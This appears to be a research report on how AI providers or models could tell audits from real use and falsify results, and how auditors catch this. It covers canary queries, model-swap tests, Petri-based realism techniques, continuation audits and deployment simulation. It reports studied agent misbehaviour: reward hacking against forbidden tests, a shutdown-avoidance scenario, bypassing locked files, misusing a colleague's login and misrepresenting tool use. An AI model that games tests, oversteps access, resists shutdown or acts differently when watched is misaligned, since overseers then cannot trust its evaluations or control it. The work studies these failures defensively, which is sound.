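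The software could recognise the official test, but it would treat a test on the road as ordinary driving. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California. Two were Volkswagens that had met the nitrogen oxide limit in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car met the limit on most routes, which made road driving in general a less likely explanation.

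Tests on three cars were not enough to prove that Volkswagen had cheated, and the company spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations. The regulators asked increasingly specific questions, ran more tests and threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee told California's regulator, against supervisors' instructions, that the cars controlled their emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. Two weeks later, Volkswagen admitted using a defeat device.

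The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 affected cars in the United States. Volkswagen agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. It had also agreed to spend about $11 billion on compensating American customers and reducing pollution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV, an engineering firm that admitted its part in the conspiracy. These sums total about $26,000 per car. If Volkswagen had earned $1,000 per car by cheating, a figure invented for illustration, cheating would have been profitable only if the chance of exposure was below about 4%.

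IAV paid a fine of $35 million. Prosecutors accepted less than the sentencing guidelines called for because a larger fine might have put the firm out of business. A company can't pay more than it has, so once fines reach that limit, only more audits or better-disguised ones can increase deterrence.

After the scandal, the European Union added a drive on public roads to the tests that new models must pass. A drive in traffic has no fixed schedule of speeds, so it is harder for a car to distinguish from ordinary use. The work had begun earlier. ICCT (2014), a report by the research group that had commissioned the American road tests, mentions a European Commission working group that was already changing the rules.

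The problem went well beyond Volkswagen. British, French and German authorities tested almost 150 diesel models on the road after the scandal, and about 90% exceeded the legal limit they had met in the laboratory, according to the University of Michigan. Many manufacturers were open about the software responsible and argued that the rules allowed it, for example to protect the engine. One common design fully cleaned the exhaust only within a certain range of outside temperatures. According to Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025*, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that a design with a range of 15°C to 33°C was a defeat device. Such a car can pass a laboratory test without recognising it, because it always runs cleanly at ordinary room temperature.

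### Where the calculation breaks down

The threshold assumes that the audited party knows the penalty, but Volkswagen apparently did not. By the company's own account, the people handling the matter in the summer of 2015 expected manageable costs, similar to those in other manufacturers' cases, partly on the advice of an American law firm. In one earlier case, General Motors paid a modest $11 million fine and recalled the cars after using the air conditioning in its early-1990s Cadillacs to tell road driving from tests. Volkswagen's account deserves some caution because the company is still defending itself in court, and the account doesn't show what the engineers expected in 2006. But if Volkswagen could misjudge the penalty just before the scandal broke, a large fine may not deter a company that has only seen small ones. An AI provider would have even fewer precedents to go by.

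The model also treats a company as one person who receives both the gain and the penalty. The supervisor who approved Volkswagen's software in November 2006 left that post around April 2007, before the cars went on sale and more than eight years before the scandal. Someone in that position might approve a plan that is bad for the company because the benefits come early and somebody else will probably face the consequences. Penalties for individuals could help. In May 2025, a German court convicted four people of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison without probation. All four have appealed.

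A third simplification is that one audit session is enough to trigger the full penalty. That is reasonable if a single answer proves the misbehaviour, as a recorded overcharge might. If the auditor needs a pattern of answers, each session the provider fails to recognise adds only part of the risk, so the provider can miss more of them and still benefit from treating auditors differently.

The calculation doesn't cover a target model that behaves better under test without anyone having planned it, although a higher penalty might give its provider a reason to look for the problem. The total variation bound still applies, because it depends on the evidence available to the model, not on anyone's motives. If audit conversations and real ones are nearly indistinguishable to the model, it can't behave very differently in the two.

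## How a recognised audit is falsified, and how falsification is caught

A provider that recognises an audit, and thinks cheating is worth the risk, can alter a few of the answers the auditor receives without changing its model. Most research on how many answers it must alter, and how an auditor could notice, deals with *classifiers*, models that sort cases into categories. The simplest ones answer yes or no, for example to a loan application.

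### How few answers have to change

Suppose a regulator sends a lender 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and compares the two approval rates. The lender passes if the difference, called the *demographic parity gap*, is at most 5 percentage points. Its model would approve 120 of the men (60%) and 108 of the women (54%), so the lender would fail by one percentage point if it answered honestly.

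If the lender knows which applications belong to the audit, it can approve two more women. Each approval raises the women's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the gap falls to 5 points and the lender passes. It can keep refusing similar women outside the audit.

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, derive the general rule. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so a change has the most effect in the smaller group. The provider must therefore change at least this many answers, rounded up:

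(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

With 400 questions split evenly between the two groups and an excess gap of 0.01, the lender would have to change 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. Uneven groups make cheating easier. To hide an excess of 5 percentage points, the lender would have to change ten answers if the groups were equal, but only two if women made up 40 of the 400 applicants.

### Canary queries

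The regulator can catch falsified answers by including *canary queries*, questions whose honest answers it already knows from another source. For example, it might have already sent the same application through the lender's public website. If the lender changes its answer to a canary query, the answer won't match the one the regulator already has.

Suppose the provider changes m of n answers, the auditor has k canaries, and each canary has a probability q of going unrecognised. Then:

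probability of detection = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

The fraction m/n is the chance that a given canary is among the changed answers. The auditor multiplies it by q because the provider will not change any canary it recognises. The cheating goes unnoticed only if none of the k canaries is among the changed answers.

With 20 perfect canaries (q = 1), the regulator would have a 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, chance of catching the lender's two changes. If the lender could recognise half the canaries, the chance would drop to 4.9%. To catch two changes 90% of the time, the regulator would need to know the honest answers to about 274 of the 400 questions, which would leave it with little need for the audit.

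### Hiding the questions in a larger set

Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps the provider from learning which answers the auditor reads. In the lending example, the regulator and the lender first agree on a larger candidate set of, say, 2,000 applications. The lender runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a database. It also sends the regulator a cryptographic digest, a short code computed from the answers, so that the lender can't change them later without being caught.

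The regulator then picks 400 applications at random and reads their answers by *private information retrieval*, a way to fetch a database entry without revealing which one. For each application, it sends an encrypted list with a one in the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The lender, which cannot decrypt the list, combines it with its database and returns the result, which the regulator decrypts to get the answer. One retrieval took about a millisecond with the smallest database that Godinot and colleagues tested and 3.6 seconds with the largest, which held 8 gigabytes.

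The lender still knows this is an audit, but it has to falsify answers across the whole candidate set. If the gap is again 6 points, bringing it down to 5 now takes ten changes instead of two. But ten changes in 2,000 answers is the same 0.5% as before, so 20 canaries would still catch the falsification only about 9.5% of the time.

The protocol helps mainly because the sample is random. The gap among the 400 applications that the regulator reads will typically differ from the gap in the full set by four or five points. A lender that stopped exactly at the tolerance would therefore fail about half the time, and to pass more reliably it has to overcorrect. The protocol's main theorem states that a provider will pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it changes this many answers:

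(true gap − tolerance + √(2 ln(4/δ) ÷ n)) × N

n is the size of the smaller group among the answers the auditor reads, and N is its size in the candidate set. For a 95% chance of passing, the square root comes to 21 points in the lending example. The lender can't overcorrect by that much, because the tolerance is only 5 points and the gap can't fall below zero. At most, it can remove the gap, which means changing 60 answers, or 3% of the total. Twenty perfect canaries would catch these changes about 46% of the time.

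This is a real improvement, but the theorem proves only that a certain number of changes is enough to pass, not that a provider has to make that many. A provider that accepted an even chance of failing could still make only ten.

Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for seven combinations of dataset and protected group, assuming a provider that wanted to hide half its gap and pass 80% of the time. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, hiding half the racial gap took 39 changes in an ordinary audit and 156 under the protocol. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. In a dataset of social media posts whose smallest group made up only 8% of the data, the chance rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

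Detection often roughly doubled, largely because of how the comparison was set up. By the paper's formula, the 80% target could not be met in any of the seven cases. The calculations therefore assume that the provider removed its whole gap under the protocol but only half of it in the ordinary audit, so it changed about twice the share of answers under the protocol.

The protocol also needs the provider's cooperation, which in practice takes a regulator with the power to demand it, so an auditor posing as a customer could not use the protocol. It also does not force the provider to answer honestly. The digest stops the lender from changing its answers after committing to them, but the lender could have used a fairer model for all 2,000 applications than the one it uses for customers.

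### Comparing the audit with the public product

The auditor needs evidence from outside the audit to find out whether customers get the same decisions. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) considers platforms that give regulators a special audit interface. It proves that an auditor who sees only this interface can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, because the answers look just like those of a fair system. The paper proposes comparing the interface's answers with a second source, such as the public product.

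The two sources rarely match exactly. For instance, a recruiter's audit interface might have a gender field, while its public application form has only a name field. The auditor can guess gender from first names, but wrong guesses create mismatches even if the company is honest. The auditor therefore estimates how many mismatches to expect from an honest company and suspects manipulation only if there are clearly more.

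In the revised paper's simulation, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and women received favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men. The platform could make its audit interface look fair by changing about a third of the women's unfavourable predictions. The auditor guessed gender with a method that was right 94.2% of the time. It detected the changes in 70% of cases with 127 cross-checks out of 750 queries, and was almost certain to detect them with about 340.

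The auditor must not take the expected number of mismatches from the platform, because a cheating platform could exaggerate it to hide its changes. The method also assumes that the platform doesn't recognise the auditor on the public product. A platform that does can falsify both sources in the same way, and the comparison won't reveal it. An announced audit may therefore need some undercover checks.

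### What the auditor already knows

An auditor may also have its own data on the correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) shows that this helps only if the auditor keeps the data private. A platform that knew what the auditor considered plausible could choose answers that were both plausible and fair. Without that knowledge, it has to change some correct answers, and an unusual number of errors can then reveal the manipulation.

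This worked well only when the task was easy. In the experiments, a platform could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph, the amount it could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor's sample grew to 5,000. In the other three cases, including predicting from census data whether someone had a job, the platform could still hide part of the gap. Even an honest platform's model makes more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor has to tolerate more errors, and a dishonest platform can hide its changes among them.

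A platform can also answer every audit question honestly and switch models afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to those questions, in case the auditor repeats them, but it can behave differently on everything else. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no way of choosing questions protects against this better than random sampling. The answer to one question then puts no limit on the answers to the others, so choosing later questions based on earlier answers doesn't help.

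In tests of four common types of model on three datasets, each audit covered a tenth of the dataset. The more flexible the model, the more its fairness could change after the audit. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models could reach almost any fairness gap.

### Looking inside the model

Companies are often reluctant to give auditors access to a model's internal workings. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how much that access helps auditors detect falsified answers. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes replaced a model's answer with the same model's answer to a similar question. A second model, acting as the auditor, had to pick out the falsified answers.

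When the auditor saw only yes-or-no answers, it did no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50), however many queries it made. Access to the model's raw score, a measure of its confidence, raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, bringing the total to about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger detector rarely helped. For measuring a fairness gap, however, data and computing power mattered more than access.

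Canaries may still be useful despite the result at chance level, because this auditor had no outside knowledge of the right answers. But 0.69 is far from reliable. The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs each, and the developer always cheated in the same way. A provider that expected such a check might try to fake the internal values too, though it would have to make them all consistent.

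Inside access can also fail if the provider has manipulated the model itself and gives everyone the same version. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) edited models to reverse the decision for one chosen person while leaving every other prediction they checked unchanged. This worked for all but one of the people they tried, with almost no loss of accuracy. Test questions don't reveal such an edit, but an auditor with the training data and code could find it.

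A developer can also train many equally accurate models and keep the one whose results suit it best. An auditor with the data and code would then find that the model did come from them. To catch this, the auditor would need the developer to register in advance how it will choose a model.

### From yes-or-no answers to free text

The rule for the minimum number of changes doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. It assumes that each changed answer moves the result by a known amount, but a provider could make every reply to an auditor slightly more careful. The auditor can reduce each reply to a yes or no, such as whether the chatbot refused, and count changes as before. But counting refusals would miss a provider that gave auditors better advice without refusing more often. Godinot and colleagues expect their 2026 results to extend to other measures if there is a known limit to how much a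 single answer can affect the result.

Canaries also become less conclusive, because a chatbot's wording is normally partly random. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 97 times out of 100 through the audit interface and 90 times out of 100 on the public product. Two identical systems would differ by this much by chance about one time in twenty. Repeating the request more times would make the auditor surer, but it would also make the audit easier to recognise.

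The protocol with hidden questions would still work for a fixed list of single messages, since the provider could store a reply to each. It doesn't suit an auditor such as Petri, which writes each message in response to the previous reply, because nobody can list all the possible conversations beforehand.

Evidence from inside the model may not carry over well either. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to tell when four large language models were lying. With full access and the most data, the detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

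Comparing two sources remains useful, but the auditor has to compare patterns across many replies instead of looking for a single wrong answer.

### Testing whether two services run the same model

The simplest way to give an auditor different answers is to use a different model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) presents a statistical test for such a swap. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of replies differ. To judge whether that difference is unusual, the auditor pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much.

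A provider can weaken this test by substituting another model for only some requests. In one experiment from *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the test did no better than chance when the provider substituted another model for 20% of requests. The test can also raise false alarms, because the same model may give noticeably different replies when it runs on different software.

The test usually needs several replies to each prompt, which ordinary users seldom ask for. A provider that noticed this pattern could send the auditor's requests to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by using natural prompts and asking for only one reply to each. The auditor generates many replies to each prompt on its own copy of the genuine model and checks where the service's reply ranks among them. If the models are the same, every rank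 is equally likely.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) accounts for differences between honest services. Providers choose their own settings, such as how much randomness to allow or how strongly to discourage repetition, and rarely publish them. These settings tend to shift all the replies together, whereas occasionally substituting another model adds a few replies that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The method therefore estimates and removes the overall shift, then counts the replies that still look very unlikely. It flags the service if the count is higher than any of the honest settings used for calibration would normally produce.

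The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 apparently honest services. When the provider sent 10% of 200 requests to another model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests never caught the main substitutes in the settings where the researchers compared the methods. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees.

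The method failed badly when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform and giving long replies. In that case, its detection rate never exceeded 7%. The method also flagged one service in 79% to 99% of audits, apparently because the service added its own instructions to each conversation, so a flag doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Because the auditor needs its own copy of the model, the method can't be used on models whose developers keep the weights private.

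### Mislabelled models from resellers

For a private model, an auditor can still compare a reseller with the official service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Real Money, Fake Models* for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested eight models at each of three resellers.

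The researchers identified the models with LLMmap, a tool that sends carefully chosen questions to a model and compares its replies with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of model and reseller, 11 didn't match the advertised model, and three more matched it poorly. At two resellers, a service sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. In tests on known models, LLMmap wrongly reported a mismatch 3% of the time, which would produce about one false mismatch among the 24 combinations.

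A mismatch doesn't prove fraud. Some services sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and substituting a newer model isn't an obvious way to cheat customers. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know what the resellers intended, and a reseller may have bought a mislabelled model.

A match doesn't prove honest service either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's official service. Its answers to harmful requests were also less dangerous than the official version's, so a safety audit through one of these resellers would have made the official model look safer than it was.

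### Llama 4 on LMArena

In April 2025, a dispute arose over a model that Meta had given directly to the evaluator LMArena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta's entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick to the public, users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on LMArena.

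LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the experimental version tended to write longer and more heavily formatted replies, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". A Meta executive also denied that the company had manipulated its scores, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

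Meta didn't need to recognise an auditor, because it chose which version to submit to LMArena. The label on that version makes this a milder case than secretly switching models, but readers of the ranking couldn't tell from it that the public version would behave differently. LMArena changed its rules and tested the public version too, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. People discovered the difference because they could use the public version and compare it with the submitted one.

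## Making AI-run audits resemble real use

Undercover checks of a public product work only if the auditor agent's sessions look like ordinary use. Researchers have tried both making invented sessions more convincing and starting from real users' sessions. They built nearly all of these methods to test models in conversations that the auditor fully controls, but live products rarely allow that control.

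### Borrowing real prompts and code

Petri's auditor normally invents the target's system prompt, tools and code. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor a folder of real system prompts, tools and codebases, with an index and tips on using them. The auditor could search the folder and copy or adapt what it found.

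They tried this on five scenarios that test for *reward hacking*, or passing a task's check without doing the task. In each scenario, a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug and forbids it to change the tests, but one of the tests is impossible to pass honestly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge. Across 50 audits, the realism win rate (how often the judge takes the audit for the real session) rose from an average of 4.6% to 32.8%. In one scenario that the researchers examined more closely, the judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often. It flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor has more trouble keeping track of a real codebase than a small invented one.

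The folder suited these scenarios well. For example, it included a real bug from the Matplotlib library for a scenario about plotting. With less relevant code, the win rate was only slightly lower, but the auditor was more likely to ignore the folder and invent its own code.

Real materials helped much less when the scenario was implausible. In another scenario, a coding agent learns that a newer model is about to replace it and can prevent its own shutdown. The win rate was close to 0% even with the folder. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the folder to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. The method also failed on chat, which matters more to someone auditing a chatbot than its success with code. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of real messages from people in unusual or vulnerable situations, but its own opening messages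 became only slightly more realistic.

Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in the more realistic audits as in the ordinary ones. This is mildly reassuring about the ordinary audits, but a judge can still identify two audits in three, so the target has plenty of reason to suspect a test. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested.

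### Letting the target criticise the audit

*Critique refinement*, one of two techniques that Ahlqvist and colleagues developed, uses copies of the target model to find out what the target would consider suspicious. In the main version, each turn of the audit works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts its next move, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation, the draft and the purpose of the test, and explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
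3. The auditor writes a new version.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.
5. After a second round of criticism, the best version meets the winners from three other drafts in a knockout, and the overall winner goes to the target.

Each turn takes 12 calls to the auditor, 8 to the critic and 11 comparisons before the target replies. The table shows the results on 149 scenarios and the estimated cost of one audit.

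| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, refined | Cost, ordinary | Cost, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The refined audits cost an estimated 18 to 29 times as much as ordinary ones, assuming more efficient software than the researchers had. Their own Sonnet 4.6 audits cost about $38 each. An AI company can afford a few hundred audits at that price, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified the refined audits at least 93% of the time.

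The same model also chose the drafts and judged the finished audits, so part of the gain may be specific to that model's judgments. That is acceptable when the aim is to convince that model, but a different one, such as a model that a provider uses to search its logs, might not find the refined audits any more convincing. Some evidence also comes from a human rater. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts in which a judge had already noticed possible suspicion, mostly without knowing which version each came from, and found less voiced suspicion in the refined audits of all four models.

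The researchers also tried spending a similar sum on longer audits, with 235 turns spread over several branches instead of 30 turns in one. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, against 28% for critique refinement in the same comparison. However, the longer audits uncovered more concerning behaviour. An auditor who wants to find as many faults as possible may therefore get more from extra turns, while one who suspects the target is behaving well because it thinks it is being tested has more reason to spend the money on realism.

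### When realism pulls the audit off course

Critique refinement pushes the auditor to leave out what it needs to test, because that is often the part of the scenario that looks suspicious. For example, the easiest way to make a fraud test look like ordinary office work is to remove the fraud. Judges scored how faithfully the auditor followed its instructions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score fell for all four targets as the researchers added more refinement. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.88 to 0.73. In a few of the GPT-5.5 audits, the auditor continued with routine work until it ran out of turns and never reached the test.

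To find the cause, Ahlqvist and colleagues took ten scenarios that were especially prone to drift and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. The score recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the test's specific goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to give advice on high-stakes messages, which protected the test but made it less realistic.

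More criticism increased both realism and drift. With 16 rounds per turn, the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 9% to 34%, while the faithfulness score fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Choosing among several drafts without criticism caused no drift but hardly improved realism. However, drift does not explain the whole gain, because the win rate also rose in scenarios where the auditor kept to its instructions.

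Refining an audit can change what it tests, even when the subject stays the same. In one scenario, the target was the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt stated this and the user opened with a bare request for MDMA. Every target refused. In the refined audit, the system prompt read like that of any online shop, and the user sounded like a customer who had lost money to a scammer. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then reversed course a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refused.

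The refined version is probably closer to how a real customer would write. But it tests whether a model notices harm that nobody points out, so an auditor can't attribute a difference between the two scores to realism alone.

### Running the target inside a real coding tool

The second technique, the Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness (DISH), replaces a coding agent's invented setup with the real program that customers use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* documents the public version, which supports Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

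The auditor's software starts a real copy of a coding tool such as Claude Code in an isolated container. Claude Code supplies its own system prompt and tool descriptions, just as it would for a customer. When the target tries to read a file or run a command, the software intercepts the call and the auditor makes up the result, but planning and bookkeeping tools run normally. Claude Code also inserts notes about its environment into the conversation, and the auditor can rewrite these to fit the invented project.

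Ahlqvist and colleagues tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios, each in two wordings. The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. For the other three models it rose by only one or two percentage points, which could be chance. Adding critique refinement gave the best result for every model, including 9% for GPT-5.5. But on routine tasks from real sessions, the combination was not consistently better than the stronger of the two techniques alone. Targets did not voice suspicion less often with DISH. The files and command results are still invented, so a target can find mistakes in them even when the program around it is real.

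### Continuing a real session

In a *continuation audit*, the auditor takes over a real user's coding session partway through, so it has less to invent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) presents the method, using sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents. A language model picks a natural place to cut each session, at the end of one of the agent's turns. The auditor reads everything before the cut, then writes the next user messages and tool results to steer the session towards the situation it wants to test. After at most three exchanges, a judge reads the whole session but scores only what the target did after the cut.

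The researchers used this to look for agents that do more than the user asked. In one situation, the user only asks questions, so the agent should not change any files. In another, the agent's login fails while a colleague's working login sits in a nearby file. In the third, the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked. They ran each situation on 100 sessions with each of three models, for a total of 900 audits.

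When the judge compared them with other real sessions, continuation audits had a win rate of 0.42, and the original sessions they came from had a win rate of 0.43. Audits that Petri built from scratch around the same situations scored 0.29. Only five of the 900 continuations contained a remark that might have expressed suspicion of a test, compared with one of the 100 real sessions.

The comparison of 0.42 with 0.43 uses 90 audits that continue only ten sessions. The choice of session accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates, so the 90 audits provide little more information than ten independent audits would. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 percentage points below the original sessions to 1.5 points above. A large loss of realism is therefore unlikely for sessions like these, but all of them involved coding.

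The judge also saw the real part of each session, which would make any continuation look more realistic. And the judge, a cheap model called DeepSeek V4 Flash, may not have been very good at spotting audits. It accepted 29% of the audits from scratch as real, whereas Opus 4.8 accepted only 2% of ordinary Petri audits in the tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues. The scenarios differed, but a better judge might well find differences between continuations and real sessions that this one missed.

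Starting several audits from the same cut makes it easy to test the effect of one change. The models bypassed the locked file in 87% to 94% of audits, but they could have mistaken the lock for a fault. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the audits with a written project rule against editing read-only files. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still did so in 13 of 100 audits.

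Continuation audits can also fail to test the behavior they are meant to test. In several audits about the colleague's login, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the login, so it had no chance to misuse it. The models misused the login in only 1% to 6% of audits, but some of the other audits may not have tested whether they would. All the sessions came from Claude Code, but none of the three targets was a Claude model. A target might notice that it had not written the earlier replies, and the study did not measure whether this happened.

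### Simulating a release with past conversations

OpenAI's *deployment simulation* uses no steering. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counts how many replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The researchers use these counts to forecast how often users will encounter each kind. After the release, they repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

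OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation's median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

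Some forecasts were much worse. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from technical differences between the simulation and the real product, and less from changes in what users asked. OpenAI may be able to fix those technical differences.

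For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need a forecast when behaviour is about to change, but they do not know beforehand which categories will change.

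The simulated conversations, in which only the last reply was new, were very hard to recognise as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations. It recognised traditional tests almost every time, though these included maths competition problems and coding benchmarks with obvious formats.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tool results for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the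 time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. Few outside auditors could assemble all of these resources.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outsiders can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

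Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in a companion study of five models, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is good enough to tell common failures from very rare ones. But for six categories related to agents' work, such as misreporting completed tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so they have little in common with a long session of agent work.

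Outside auditors usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error only slightly for the categories that involve misalignment, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it mattered much more for judging whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check the replies for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. Behaviour in everyday conversations may therefore be some guide to behaviour in high-stakes situations. But the researchers also consider the possibility that Petri's overall score largely reflects ordinary faults, such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. In that case, neither ranking is much of a guide to rare,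 dangerous behaviour.

### What the logs leave out

Privacy limits how even the provider can use real conversations. OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying details. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts do not cover any differences in how people behave in those. OpenAI did not release the conversations, so outsiders cannot repeat the main study.

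Rare failures are a harder problem. If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a sample of n is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 9.5% chance of including it at least once. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends continuing adversarial tests. Oversampling conversations that look risky, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, could reduce the number of conversations needed.

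Auditors cannot use old conversations to test how a model behaves in situations that have not happened yet. If nobody has let a model run a power station, for example, there is no log of what it does when it finds falsified emissions data there. An auditor has to invent that situation, and the model may recognise that it is invented. Continuation audits are a compromise in which the auditor adds the critical event to a real session, but the event must plausibly follow from what came before.

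### Using these methods on a live product

An outside auditor of a live product controls less of the conversation than a developer testing its own model, and must also avoid being recognized by the provider.

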